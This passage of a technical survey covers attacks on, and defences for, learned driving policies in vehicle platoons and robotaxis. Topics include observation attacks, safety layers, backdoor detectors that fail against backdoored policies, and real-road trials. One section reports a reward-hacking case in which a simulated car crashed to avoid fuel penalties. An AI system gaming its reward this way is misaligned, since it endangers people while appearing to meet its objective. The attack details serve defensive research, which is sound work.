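The attacker makes one vehicle misjudge the position and speed of a neighbour, as a broken sensor or a false message might. The simulator picks the vehicle and the neighbour at random. A neural network receives the observations of all four vehicles and chooses the size of the error within a fixed limit. Its reward is the negative of the team's total reward.

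Shi and colleagues use a learned attacker because random errors are often too small or too badly timed to teach the vehicles much. Choosing useful errors by hand is also difficult, because it is not easy to predict which ones will disrupt a neural network.

Each vehicle also has a network with memory that learns to check the vehicle's observations. The network compares the latest observation of each neighbour with that neighbour's recent motion, then estimates the probability that the observation is wrong and the neighbour's true position and speed. Training it is straightforward because the simulator provides the true values. The driving policy receives the original observation along with both estimates, so it can still vary how much it relies on the correction.

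In a test with 69,456 observations, the network detected 95.8% of the errors and raised 37 false alarms. About 14% of the observations were wrong, far more than a working vehicle should encounter. If the detection and false-alarm rates stayed the same but only one observation in 1,000 were wrong, about two alarms in five would be false.

The corrections reduced the average position error from 9.1 to 3.4 metres, which is still over a fifth of a 15-metre platoon gap. Errors that grew slowly were harder to detect. In one example, the network did not detect the fault until the error had reached 4 metres.

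All three methods in the table had trained with errors chosen by an attacker. Shi and colleagues tested the best of six training runs for each method. They trained a new attacker against each finished policy, which is a much stronger test than reusing the old one.

| Errors during the test | Standard algorithm | New method without memory | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.1% collisions | 10.1% | 2.4% |
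| Random | 19.6% | 19.0% | 10.4% |
| Chosen by a newly trained attacker | 21.6% | 15.2% | 10.1% |

The full method was clearly the best in every comparison, and most of its advantage came from the memory network. Against a new attacker, the full method had less than half as many collisions as the standard algorithm.

Shi and colleagues describe the full method's performance under attack as close to performance without faults. This holds for the averages over all six runs. The full method had collisions in 12.5% of runs under attack, while a standard policy that had never been exposed to faults had collisions in 11.3% of runs without them. But for the best policy, errors raised the collision rate about fourfold, from 2.4% to 10.1%. Even 2.4% would be unacceptable on a road, although Shi and colleagues made the task difficult on purpose, with tight gaps and varied starting speeds.

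The method does not cover every false observation. It assumes that each vehicle always knows its own position and speed, and that the attacker cannot invent or hide a vehicle. The test therefore excludes phantom cars like those in the attacks on shared perception.

Hostile driving could also cause errors in the memory network. The network treats a sudden departure from normal motion as a sign of a faulty observation, so if a hostile driver really moves that way, the vehicle might replace a correct observation with a wrong estimate. The published tests include only false observations, so they do not show how often this would happen.

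### Concentrating on the dangerous moments

Most errors in a car's observations are harmless because nothing is close enough to hit. *Sparse Threats, Focused Defense* (Wei, Fan and colleagues, 2026) therefore introduces CARRL (criticality-aware robust reinforcement learning), which trains a policy mainly on the few moments when an error could cause a crash. The policy controls the speed of one car turning left across oncoming traffic, not a team of cooperating cars.

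The attacker in CARRL can alter the car's observations at no more than 5 of the 30 steps in each run, so it has to learn when an error matters. It earns a reward only if the car crashes. The car's own reward at each step is

$$r = \frac{v}{v_{\max}} - c$$

where $v$ is its speed, $v_{\max}$ is the maximum speed, and $c$ is 1 if it crashes and 0 otherwise.

The attacker's reward is therefore no longer the exact negative of the car's. If it were, the attacker could also gain by slowing the car down, which Wei and colleagues argue would distract the attacker from finding dangerous errors.

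Rare attacks leave the car with few examples to learn from. CARRL stores attacked and normal moments separately and takes half of each training batch from each store. It also requires the car to behave almost the same whether it receives the true observation $s$ or the altered one $\tilde{s}$:

$$D\big(\pi(\cdot \mid s)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot \mid \tilde{s})\big) \le \epsilon$$

where $D$ measures how much the probabilities of the car's actions differ and $\epsilon$ is a small number. The requirement applies on average to the attacked moments only.

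The table shows how often the car completed the turn without a collision. PPO is a standard reinforcement learning method with no special protection. The next column gives the best result among the six methods that Wei and colleagues compared with CARRL.

| Size of the errors | PPO | Best of the other methods | CARRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Small | 17.8% | 68.0% | 96.3% |
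| Medium | 12.7% | 48.2% | 95.6% |
| Large | 10.0% | 38.7% | 61.3% |

Without an attack, the CARRL car averaged 11.0 m/s, 15% slower than the PPO car's 13.0 m/s. Wei and colleagues consider this a reasonable trade-off for more cautious driving. The lower speed also makes the result harder to interpret, because a slower car has more time to avoid a crash whatever its training. Testing a PPO car held to 11 m/s would show how much of the protection comes from the lower speed alone.

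Training under constant attack can make a policy drive worse when there is no attack. DARRL, an earlier method of this type, crashed in 18% of turns without an attack. Wei and colleagues suggest that such training includes too little normal traffic for policies to learn to drive well in it.

They also trained a version of their own method under constant attack, then tested both versions under constant attack. CARRL had fewer collisions but completed slightly fewer turns, which suggests it ran out of time more often. Under the largest errors in the main test, the CARRL car still crashed in 39% of turns.

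### What the theory guarantees

Experiments can test defences only against attackers that somebody has trained. In state-adversarial multi-agent reinforcement learning, mathematicians have studied whether a best defence exists when an adversary can change what each agent observes.

*Robustness to Multi-Modal Environment Uncertainty in MARL using Curriculum Learning* (2023) summarises a proof by He and colleagues about a game in which every agent has its own adversary. They proved that, under certain conditions, the game has a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no agent or adversary can gain by changing its own strategy alone. They did this by showing that the game is equivalent to a two-player zero-sum game with finitely many strategies.

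*What is the Solution for State-Adversarial Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning?* (2022) shows that there may be no policy that is best in every situation. If an adversary can make an open gap on the main road look closed, and a closed gap look open, a car on the slip road cannot tell the two apart. A policy that tends to go does well when the gap is open and badly when it is closed, while the opposite is true of a policy that tends to wait.

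The paper therefore proposes a weaker goal, which it calls a robust agent policy. This policy gives the best worst-case result on average over the possible starting situations. The paper proves that one always exists when there are finitely many situations and actions. In the example, the right choice would depend on how often the gap is really open.

These results show that a best possible policy exists, but not that training a neural network will find it or that its worst case will be safe enough. If the adversary is powerful, even vehicles following that policy may crash often. The proofs also assume an adversary who changes observations, so they don't cover a stranger who interferes only by driving.

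### A controller that can overrule the policy

A safety layer is a separate controller between the policy and the car's engine, brakes and steering. It changes the policy's output if the resulting action would be dangerous. This check does not depend on why the policy produced that output, so in principle it is useful against weaknesses that nobody has found, including backdoors.

Many safety layers use a control barrier function. The designer chooses a function $b(x)$ of the traffic situation $x$ that is positive when the car is safe, zero at the edge of safety and negative beyond it. In a single lane, $b$ could be the gap to the car ahead minus the smallest safe gap. The layer then allows only those controls $u$ (acceleration and steering) that satisfy

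$$\dot{b}(x,u) + \alpha\big(b(x)\big) \ge 0$$

where $\dot{b}$ is the rate at which the safety margin changes, and $\alpha$ is an increasing function with $\alpha(0)=0$.

The condition limits how fast the margin can shrink. Suppose that $\alpha(b) = 0.5b$, with distances in metres and time in seconds. The car may then close in at up to 5 m/s with 10 metres to spare, at up to 1 m/s with 2 metres to spare, and not at all with nothing to spare. A car that starts with a positive margin therefore keeps one, as long as the layer has accurate information about the situation and can always find a control that meets the condition.

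*Safety Guaranteed Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Hierarchical Control* (Zhang, Ahmad and colleagues, 2023) combines such a layer with a learned policy for connected vehicles. The policy makes tactical decisions, such as changing lane or choosing how hard to accelerate. A second controller plans a short distance ahead and finds the steering and acceleration that follow each decision as closely as the barrier condition allows. The safe region around another vehicle is an ellipse that grows with the car's own speed.

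To allow for errors, the layer assumes that each measurement $\hat{x}$ differs from the truth by some unknown error $w$ no larger than $\varepsilon$. It then requires the condition to hold for the worst error within that limit:

$$\min_{\|w\| \le \varepsilon}\Big[\dot{b}(\hat{x}-w,u) + \alpha\big(b(\hat{x}-w)\big)\Big] \ge 0$$

Zhang and colleagues tested the design in the CARLA simulator. At a junction, two human-driven cars ran a red light while three connected cars were crossing. On a highway, one of three human-driven cars braked suddenly in front of the connected cars. The researchers ran each design 50 times without errors and 50 times with each of three types of error in the observed positions and speeds. The ranges in the table cover all four conditions. A higher efficiency score means faster progress.

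| Design | Junction: runs with collisions, out of 50 | Junction: efficiency | Highway: runs with collisions, out of 50 | Highway: efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned policy, no safety layer | 30–41 | 139–149 | 34–38 | about 74 |
| Learned policy, simpler barrier layer | 0–3 | 61–68 | 0–2 | 56–61 |
| Full design | 0 | 161–163 | 0 | 162–169 |

The learned policy alone crashed in most runs, so nearly all the safety came from the safety layer. The layer's effect on efficiency depended on how well it worked with the policy. The simpler layer cut efficiency by more than half at the junction, while the full design was more efficient than the policy alone. Part of this gain probably came from the full design's better driving controller rather than from the barrier condition.

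The full design also trains the policy to allow for the worst effect errors could have. Without this training, the design still had no collisions. Its efficiency was about 4% lower at the junction and about the same on the highway.

No collisions in 400 runs is a strong result for a simulator, but if the runs are treated as one sample, it is still compatible with a true collision rate of up to about 0.75% per run.

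### When the safety layer's own inputs are wrong

The guarantee depends on the error limit $\varepsilon$. Zhang and colleagues assume that each car knows its own state exactly and that errors about other vehicles stay below this limit. They tested the layer with random or roughly constant errors, but not with errors chosen by an attacker to defeat it.

If the error in a false message exceeds the limit, the layer calculates a safe distance from the wrong position for the other car and may allow a dangerous action even though its safety condition appears to hold. Raising the limit does not help when a vehicle is missing from the data, because the layer has no position to correct.

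A higher limit also makes the gaps longer, because each extra metre of possible position error adds about a metre to the gap the car has to keep. If the layer had to allow for the average 9-metre error in the experiment by Shi and colleagues, a platoon's 15-metre gaps would grow to about 24 metres, and the platoon would lose much of its benefit.

If the policy and the layer rely on the same V2V messages, one false message can mislead both. It is therefore better for the layer to use the car's own radar, like the sensor-based limits on radio commands described earlier for conventional platoons.

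If its inputs are correct, the layer should also block the insurance backdoor, as separate emergency braking would. This is a prediction from the mathematics, because Zhang and colleagues did not test a backdoored policy.

The layer can also fail with perfect information, because a sudden cut-in may leave no braking or steering that satisfies the condition. During training, Zhang and colleagues penalise the policy whenever its decision leaves the layer without a safe control. This teaches the policy to avoid such situations, but another driver can still create one.

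### Safe but stuck in traffic

A layer that enforces a barrier condition based on distance does not prevent congestion, because a car that stands still and lets everyone pass usually satisfies the condition. The layer therefore does not stop a hostile driver from slowing a platoon down.

An attacker who cannot cause crashes may cause delays instead. Shi and colleagues observed this when they trained their attacker against a fixed policy that had been trained only with random errors. The collision rate rose only from 12.9% to 13.3%, but the team took about 7% longer to merge. In one example, a vehicle received a false position for its neighbour and slowed down to avoid a crash that would not have happened. Two other vehicles braked in turn.

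A designer could add a second condition that limits unnecessary braking, but the layer would have to ignore that condition whenever it conflicted with avoiding a collision. So anyone who can create a real danger, or a convincing false one, could still make the cars brake.

### Searching a policy for a backdoor

Adversarial training is unlikely to remove a backdoor if the simulated attacker never performs the trigger. Researchers have therefore developed methods to search for traces of a backdoor in the network or its behaviour.

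Activation clustering examines the network's activations, the numbers its internal units produce for each input. A clean example and a poisoned example may lead to the same action for different reasons, so their activations should differ. The method works like this:

1. Run the training examples through the network and record the activations in its last hidden layer.
2. Sort the examples by the action the network chooses.
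3. For each action, reduce the activations to a few dimensions and divide them into two clusters.
4. If the clusters are clearly separate, inspect the examples in them for poisoning.

Spectral signatures use the same activations but look for outliers. Let $h_i$ be the activations for example $i$, $\bar{h}$ their average, and $v$ the direction in which they vary most. Each example gets the score

$$\big(v \cdot (h_i - \bar{h})\big)^2$$

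Poisoned examples should have unusually high scores, so the developer can remove the highest-scoring examples and train again.

BIRD was built for reinforcement learning and instead detects backdoors from changes in reward. It generates an artificial trigger and runs the policy in a simulator with and without it. If the reward drops much more sharply with the trigger than it ever does in normal operation, BIRD reports a backdoor.

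Two groups of researchers tested their own attacks, the traffic-smoothing car's backdoor and BLAST, against some of these methods. The BLAST tests used StarCraft teams trained with VDN, QMIX and MAPPO.

| Backdoored policy | Activation clustering | Spectral signatures | BIRD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic-smoothing car | Failed | Failed | No result |
| BLAST, team of eight | Failed on VDN | Failed on VDN | Failed on all three |
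| BLAST, team of three | No result | No result | Detected only with VDN |
| BLAST, team of five | No result | No result | Detected only with MAPPO |

BIRD found the backdoor in two of nine StarCraft teams, with no obvious pattern. It succeeded in the team of three that used VDN but not in the other two VDN teams.

Clustering failed just as clearly for the traffic-smoothing car. The score for how well the data divide into two clusters was 0.75 with the poisoned examples and 0.74 for genuine data alone. The detectors in the BLAST test also failed, even though they received 950 samples known to come from the backdoor's operation, along with 28,000 clean ones. A developer who had bought a finished policy would not have those backdoor samples, so detection would be harder in practice.

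The researchers who ran these tests wanted to show that their attacks were hard to detect, so they may have tuned the detectors less carefully than a defender would. The failures are still plausible, because activation clustering and spectral signatures come from work on image recognition, where the trigger is present in a single input. A manoeuvre consists of ordinary measurements spread over time, so a detector probably has to examine whole sequences. How to do that reliably is still an open problem.

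The method in *PolicyCleanse* (2022) seems better suited to manoeuvres. It was developed for competitive games, where the trigger is a series of actions by an opponent, and it uses reinforcement learning to search for possible trigger actions. According to the paper, an attacker who knows about the method can make the search less effective, but this would also make the backdoor weaker and easier to notice.

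Such a search may be difficult in traffic. Some of the poisoned policies described earlier ignored inputs that almost matched the trigger. If a search improves its guesses step by step, there would be little sign from such a policy that a guess was close.

*BehaviorGuard* (2026) instead monitors the policy while it is running for signs of a triggered backdoor. This avoids having to find the trigger in advance. But the car in Yu and Liu's experiment typically crashed within seconds of the trigger, so the monitor would have to raise the alarm and a safe fallback controller would have to take over in that time.

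*BehaviorGuard* measures how much removing a backdoor can lower performance, although its tests use games rather than vehicles. A cooperative team trained with QMIX won 99.1% of games before any defence, about 94% after treatment with BIRD and 98.6% after ordinary retraining. In one competitive game, however, retraining reduced the win rate from 48.7% to 37.3%. Retraining therefore does not always cause the large loss that Peng and colleagues measured, but developers have to check for it each time.

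### Protection and cost compared

| Defence | Threat covered | Evidence | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining against fixed attackers | Hostile behaviour by those attackers | Peng and colleagues: success under attack rose from 0% to 80% in StarCraft. Sharif and Marijan: collisions fell with one attacker and rose with another | Success without attack fell from 95% to 35% in StarCraft; not measured for the cars |
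| PATROL | One known opponent | Peng and colleagues: 82% success under attack, but 38% after the attackers changed | Small: 98% success without attack |
| Training with a learning attacker, plus correction of observations | False positions and speeds of neighbouring vehicles | Shi and colleagues: 10.1% collisions against a new attacker, compared with 21.6% for a standard algorithm | Merging took about 1% longer without faults |
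| CARRL | Brief tampering with one car's observations | Wei and colleagues: 96% success with small errors, 61% with large ones | 15% lower speed without attack |
| Barrier safety layer | Dangerous commands, if errors stay within a known limit | Zhang and colleagues: no collisions in 400 simulated runs with the full design | More than half the efficiency at a junction with a simple layer; no loss with the full design |
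| Activation clustering and spectral signatures | Backdoors | Both failed on the traffic-smoothing car and on a BLAST team | Access to the network's activations and to examples that contain the trigger |
| BIRD | Backdoors | Detected BLAST in two of nine teams | About 5 percentage points of a QMIX team's win rate when used to remove a backdoor |

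## What has been seen on real roads?

Nearly all the attacks and defences described so far have been tested only in simulators or on small robots. How much they matter today depends on which automated vehicles people use and what other road users already do to those vehicles. Few platoons carry freight on public roads. Robotaxis don't drive cooperatively, but they have driven much further and provide better evidence of how people behave around a car with no driver.

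### From road trains to driverless trucks

Engineers demonstrated platoons long before anyone tried to sell them. In 1997, radio-linked cars drove in a platoon at high speed on Interstate 15 in San Diego (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2024, *Traffic Control via Connected and Automated Vehicles*). The American consortium behind the demonstration ended soon afterwards, when the government cut its research budget.

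The European SARTRE project ran from 2009 to 2012 and planned for platoons of up to eight vehicles, including a lead vehicle with a professional driver. In a 2012 test on a public road in Spain, three cars followed a truck at up to 90 km/h with gaps of no more than 6 metres. At that speed, a car covers 6 metres in about a quarter of a second.

In April 2016, the Dutch government invited truck makers to bring platoons to Rotterdam from their bases in three countries. According to the World Economic Forum's *These trucks have just driven themselves across Europe* (2016), one set of trucks travelled more than 2,000 km and crossed four borders.

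The American company Peloton Technology tried to turn truck platooning into a product. Its system linked two trucks by radio and controlled the rear truck's accelerator and brakes, while both drivers kept steering. A remote centre approved each pairing after checking the road, weather and traffic. In a 2013 test in Utah with an 11-metre gap, the rear truck used 10% less fuel and the front truck 4.5% less. Peloton first promised to start selling the system in 2017, then by the end of 2018. The company closed in the summer of 2021.

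Other automated trucking companies failed around the same time, including Starsky Robotics (2020), Embark (2023) and TuSimple (2024), according to *Rationale Behind Human-Led Autonomous Truck Platooning* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026). Most of the companies that survived went on to build trucks that drive alone. In 2025, Aurora began regular deliveries between Dallas and Houston with nobody on board.

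Economics may explain the shift. Two Peloton trucks saved some fuel but still needed two drivers. A driverless truck saves a driver's wages and has no legal limit on its operating hours. Lu and colleagues report that some of Aurora's trucks are due to run for more than 20 hours a day. Volvo, which took part in SARTRE, now plans to run trucks without safety drivers on American highways from early 2027, according to FreightWaves' *Volvo Autonomous Solutions to remove safety drivers in Q1 2027*.

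A truck that drives alone has no platoon leader whose messages an attacker could falsify, and no follower a few metres behind. It still has to react to the cars around it, so it remains exposed to hostile driving.

### Platoons in 2025 and 2026

Lu and colleagues argue that platoons are worth trying again as a step towards driverless freight. In their proposal, a professional drives the first truck and deals with snow, roadworks and anything else unexpected, while automated trucks follow. The followers could drive alone as the technology improves. Several current programmes use roughly this design.

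Truck News' *Kratos completes cross-country autonomous platooning deployment* describes a two-truck platoon that carried racing equipment from Charlotte, North Carolina, to San Diego in 2026. A person drove the first truck, and a safety rider supervised the automated one behind. Kratos, a defence company, has also worked with Ohio and Indiana on an Interstate 70 pilot. Trucking Info reported that the haulage company Ease Logistics would use a pair of radio-linked trucks on paying routes in a separate Ohio programme.

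China has more ambitious plans. Pakistan Times' *China Tests AI-Powered Truck Convoys With One Driver Leading Multiple Vehicles* reports that the self-driving company Pony.ai received approval in December 2024 to test platoons on highways between Beijing, Tianjin and Hebei. A safety operator sits in the lead truck, and the following trucks may travel with nobody at the wheel. Pony.ai and the manufacturer SANY have developed a platoon with four following trucks, which SANY estimates would cut the cost per kilometre by about 29%. Human-led platoons have also moved containers at Shanghai's Yangshan Port, where routes are more predictable than on a public highway.

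It is unclear how many trucks drive this way, because Pony.ai's figures don't separate platoons from trucks that drive alone. In its statement *Scaling Autonomous Freight* (2026), the company reports a fleet of about 200 trucks in November 2025 and expects 500 to 1,000 of a newer model over the next two to three years. Some of the existing trucks are entirely driverless and others carry safety drivers, according to The Standard's *China's Pony.ai unveils latest robotruck model as it targets European sales*.

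Coverage of these programmes often mentions artificial intelligence, but that could mean software that recognises lanes in a camera image. Neither Truck News nor Pakistan Times describes trucks that learned a driving policy together. Attacks on trucks trained together may therefore not yet apply to any platoon in commercial use, while attacks on messages and conventional controllers apply to platoons that exist now.

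Other drivers already disrupt real platoons. *Cooperative Truck Platooning on Canadian Public Roads during a Winter Season* describes a trial with time gaps of 3 to 5 seconds, or 75 to 125 metres at 90 km/h, which leaves plenty of room for a car to pull in. On flat roads, platooning reduced the following truck's fuel use by 5.8% on average. When other vehicles cut in and out, the follower used 20.6% more fuel than the leader.

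The trucks' loads varied from trip to trip, so the second figure is only a rough measure of the cut-ins' effect on fuel use. But ordinary drivers who meant no harm seem to have eliminated the saving. An attacker who only wanted to waste a haulage company's fuel would not need the optimised manoeuvres from the simulations.

### A hundred cars on Interstate 24

Learned control has been tested on a real motorway in a different form. In November 2022, a group of universities working with carmakers sent about 100 partly automated cars into the morning rush hour on Interstate 24 near Nashville. The CIRCLES project was meant to smooth out stop-and-go waves for all traffic, much like the traffic-smoothing car on the simulated ring road. *Reinforcement Learning Based Oscillation Dampening* (Jang, Lichtlé and colleagues, 2024) describes it as the largest test of its kind up to 2023.

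The cars had human drivers who steered, and they did not form a platoon. They spread out among ordinary traffic and sent nothing to one another. Lee and colleagues describe a system with two layers:

1. A program on a central server, the speed planner, estimated how fast traffic was moving along the road. It combined reports that the test cars sent every second with commercial traffic data that were about three minutes old. It then sent each car a target speed over the mobile phone network.
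2. A controller in each car used the target speed and the car's own measurements to decide how to drive.

Before the test, the researchers compared 12 controllers in simulation, seven designed by hand and five trained by reinforcement learning. A learned controller gave the best balance of fuel economy, speed and traffic flow for cars that only allowed changes to their ACC settings. The Nissan Rogues, which made up most of the fleet, used it. The Toyotas allowed direct control of acceleration and ran a different controller.

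The learned controller changed the speed and gap settings of the Nissan's factory ACC, as a driver would with the buttons on the steering wheel. The factory system still followed the car ahead and braked. Further limits kept the speed setting close to the car's recent speed.

This design also gave other drivers little direct influence over the policy. To work on many types of car, the policy received only a yes-or-no signal for whether there was a vehicle within about 80 metres, not that vehicle's distance or speed. An unusual manoeuvre within that range would have registered only as a "yes". The factory ACC did measure the vehicle ahead, so the car would still have slowed if that vehicle braked suddenly.

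During training, the first version of the reward penalised the simulated car for using fuel and for accelerating, and Jang and colleagues found that the car crashed to avoid further penalties. It also left very large gaps. The crashes stopped after they added the fuel use of the 24 human-driven cars behind the car to the reward and made the policy consider a longer period. The badly chosen reward had produced a dangerous policy without any tampering, and the researchers caught it in the simulator.

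### What the cameras recorded

A system of 276 cameras tracked traffic along 4.2 miles of the road. It recorded about 600,000 partial journeys each morning, most of them only a few hundred metres long.

The researchers could not know what the traffic would have done without the test cars, so they compared vehicles close behind a test car with vehicles further back. Comparing days would have been unreliable because traffic differs from day to day and bad weather kept most of the fleet off the road on the Tuesday.

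Speeds varied less close behind a test car. On the Friday, in the slower traffic, a combined measure of variation in speed and acceleration was 29% lower within 300 metres behind a test car than 300 to 600 metres behind. Estimated fuel use was also lower within 300 metres.

The fuel result is harder to interpret. Jang and colleagues calculated fuel use per second from each vehicle's speed and acceleration, and vehicles close behind the test cars were also moving more slowly. A slower car usually burns less fuel per second even if it isn't driven more smoothly, so fuel per mile would have been a better test. The project's reported 9% gain in fuel economy comes from a simulation in which 4% of the vehicles ran the learned controller.

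The test is good evidence that a learned policy can run safely in real traffic when a conventional system does the braking, but weaker evidence of how much traffic such a policy can smooth. The test did not involve multi-agent reinforcement learning, because the researchers trained one car at a time and only the server coordinated the cars.

Another driver can switch this kind of control off. *Traffic smoothing using explicit local controllers* (2023) describes a Toyota RAV4 that weakened a stop-and-go wave on the same motorway with a hand-designed controller. Like the factory ACC, the controller could disengage without any action by the driver if another car cut in closely or the car ahead braked very hard. In slow traffic the controller could not restart by itself, so the driver had to follow its commands using the pedals while a researcher watched the screen.

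Handing control back to the driver is sensible when the system can no longer handle the situation, but it also lets anyone interrupt the automation temporarily by pulling in too close. This is a milder form of the disbanding attack on platoons and requires no equipment. The experiment did not measure how often deliberate attempts would succeed.

### Road signs that learned to cooperate

Multi-agent reinforcement learning has been running on the same motorway since March 2024, with speed-limit signs rather than vehicles as the agents. *Real-World Deployment and Assessment of a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning-Based Variable Speed Limit* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes 67 signs along 17 miles, which made about 35 million decisions in the first six months.

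Every 30 seconds, each sign selects a speed limit between 30 and 70 mph. It receives the average traffic speed and density from nearby roadside radars, along with the limit the next sign down the road has just selected. All the signs run the same policy, which the researchers trained in a simulator with eight signs on a seven-mile road.

Fixed rules then check the learned policy's decisions. The software removes any choice that would make the speed limit drop by more than 10 mph from one sign to the next as drivers approach a jam. Another rule keeps the posted limit close to the speed of traffic. Up to 98% of the policy's decisions take effect unchanged, and the safety rules override the rest.

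The learned algorithm warned drivers of slowing traffic 14% more accurately than the earlier one on the same road, and responded to unexpected jams with 75% less delay. The crash rate fell by 26% after the signs came into use, but this figure compares one year with another, so other changes on the road could have contributed. It also covers the whole system of variable limits and does not separate the effect of the learned algorithm from that of the earlier one.

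These signs depend on external inputs as much as any car does, since every driver who passes a radar affects the average speed. One slow car would change the average little on a four-lane road. Several cars driving slowly side by side would change it more, and signs further back would also lower their limits, as they are designed to do in a real jam. But the attackers would only lower the displayed limit on a stretch of road where they were already holding up traffic. Manipulating this system is much less dangerous than manipulating a platoon because its decisions are so limited.

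### Why a car that always yields invites people to push in

Robotaxis face a more ordinary kind of manipulation. In *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies*, a Wall Street Journal report from San Francisco, Bindley (2025) writes that Waymo's cars used to wait if they reached a stop sign at the same time as another car. They also always let in drivers who wanted to get around a car that was turning left.

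Game theory explains why this is a problem. Suppose a driver wants to turn across a robotaxi's path. The robotaxi yields with probability $q$. If it does, the driver saves some time, worth $g$. If it does not, the driver suffers a cost $c$, such as a crash. On average, pushing in pays when

$$q\,g > (1-q)\,c, \qquad \text{or} \qquad q > \frac{c}{c+g}$$

If a crash is 1,000 times as bad as the wait, the driver has to be more than 99.9% sure that the other car will yield. Nobody can be that sure of a human driver, who may be stubborn or looking at a phone. With a car that always yields, $q$ equals 1, and pushing in is the better choice however bad a crash would be.

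This is a version of the game of chicken, in which each player wants the other to give way and both do worst if neither does. A player known to give way every time will keep losing. A robotaxi company has many cars with the same software, so a driver who learns that one of them always gives way can take advantage of them all.

Lowering $q$ to slightly below 99.9% would be a terrible remedy, although the formula suggests it would be enough, because some of the drivers the vehicles hit would have made an honest mistake. A fleet that met 10,000 such conflicts a day and refused to yield in one of every 1,000 would have about ten crashes or near misses a day.

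Acting as though the car will not stop does not work for long either, because regular drivers on its routes will find out that it always brakes at the last moment.

The better option is to reduce what others can gain while keeping the brakes as reliable as before. A car can leave fewer openings by taking its turn promptly at a stop sign or by following the vehicle ahead more closely. Platoons already do something similar by keeping short gaps. Few drivers would try to enter a 6-metre gap, but the 75-metre gaps in the Canadian trial left plenty of room to cut in.

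### What assertive driving costs

Waymo has deliberately made its cars more assertive. Chris Ludwick, a Waymo product manager, told Bindley that the cars had become "confidently assertive" and that this was necessary to run a larger service in a busy city. Overly passive cars also disrupt traffic. A car that never crosses a double yellow line will wait behind a parked delivery truck until the truck leaves, so Waymo's cars now drive around it, as most people would.

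One passenger who used to avoid taking Waymos downtown now finds them as capable as an Uber driver. At a crossing, a pedestrian had barely cleared the front of a Waymo when it began to accelerate. Police in San Bruno stopped another after an illegal U-turn, but at the time they could not ticket a driverless car. Bindley also saw a Waymo at a four-way stop set off alongside the car next to it instead of waiting its turn.

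These anecdotes do not establish whether the cars became more dangerous. Waymo reports 91% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers would have had, but that figure does not compare its cars before and after the change. A useful comparison would count hard braking and near misses with pedestrians for each software version on the same streets.

A robotaxi that defends its place in traffic may leave less margin for error for pedestrians at crossings, who gain nothing from its assertiveness, including those who never tried to take advantage of the cars. The strongest case for assertiveness is therefore in disputes between cars at low speed, where a mistake would dent a door. Near pedestrians, it makes sense for robotaxis to keep yielding as they did before, even though some people will exploit it.

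### Opportunists, harassers and attackers

A driver who cuts in front of a robotaxi wants to get somewhere sooner without crashing, and will stop cutting in when it no longer saves time.

Harassment has a different purpose, and assertive driving does nothing to prevent it. In San Francisco in 2023, activists who opposed robotaxis stopped them by placing objects on their bonnets. In 2024, two men in the city stood in front of a Waymo and demanded the passenger's phone number. The car waited, and the passenger could not leave safely. No acceptable policy would let the car drive at the men, so protection has to come from cameras, remote staff who answer quickly, and the police.

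A deliberate attacker wants the automation itself to fail and may spend a long time looking for a way to cause that, as the trained adversarial drivers do in simulation. Researchers carried out all the attacks measured in the earlier sections as experiments. In the one closest to normal driving, Gunter and colleagues connected a device to an ACC car and then brought it to a stop on an isolated road.

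A lack of reports would be weak evidence that nobody has attacked a working platoon by driving near it, because there have been few platoons to attack and a successful attack could look like bad driving.

Bad driving is also a much more common explanation. Lu and colleagues collected 53 major truck crashes in North America between 2021 and 2026, and in 13 of them the main cause was something another road user did, such as crossing the centre line or failing to yield. If a car swerved in front of a platoon, an investigator should therefore consider an ordinary mistake first.

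### Failures without an attacker

Automated cars can also disrupt one another with no outsider involved. In the summer of 2024, Waymos in a San Francisco car park kept the neighbours awake by honking at each other at night. Waymo had programmed its cars to honk when another vehicle reversed too close to them. The rule is reasonable on a street, but the company had not allowed for dozens of its own cars trying to park in the same place.

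A more serious case came on 20 December 2025, when a power cut turned off traffic lights across much of San Francisco. Waymo's cars stopped at junctions and blocked traffic, and the company suspended its service. Waymo said that its cars normally treat a dead traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes send a request to remote staff to confirm that it is safe to go. So many requests arrived at once that the staff could not keep up.

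Each request was cautious and sensible. The trouble arose because many cars followed the same rule and depended on the same small group of people, so testing one car at one dead traffic light would not have revealed it. An attacker who could create the same conditions could cause the same trouble without breaking into any car.

The Nashville test had a smaller failure of this kind. Its central speed planner went offline for about ten minutes on the Wednesday. On the Thursday it responded slowly or not at all, because one of its database queries had become too demanding. Jang and colleagues report no crash as a result, and the cars still had their factory ACC and a human at the wheel. A platoon with 6-metre gaps has much less time to cope with losing its shared information.

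### Whether the rules cover hostile driving

The main rules treat security and safety separately, and neither clearly covers hostile driving. UN Regulation 155, which many countries apply to new vehicles, requires manufacturers to manage cybersecurity risks. Its example threats include forged radio messages during platooning and Sybil attacks, but it concentrates on communications, software, data and servers, and a stranger can brake in front of a platoon without tampering with any of these. ISO/SAE 21434, the engineering standard for vehicle cybersecurity, describes how to analyse threats but gives no complete list, so a manufacturer could include hostile manoeuvres but does not have to name them. ISO 21448, a safety standard, covers dangerous behaviour in a system that has no fault, such as a car that misjudges an unusual manoeuvre. It includes reasonably foreseeable misuse but excludes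 cybersecurity threats and deliberate abuse. This gives manufacturers good reason to test a hostile manoeuvre that could also happen by accident. Safety and security teams could both miss a manoeuvre that only an attacker would find, unless they agree on who should look for it.
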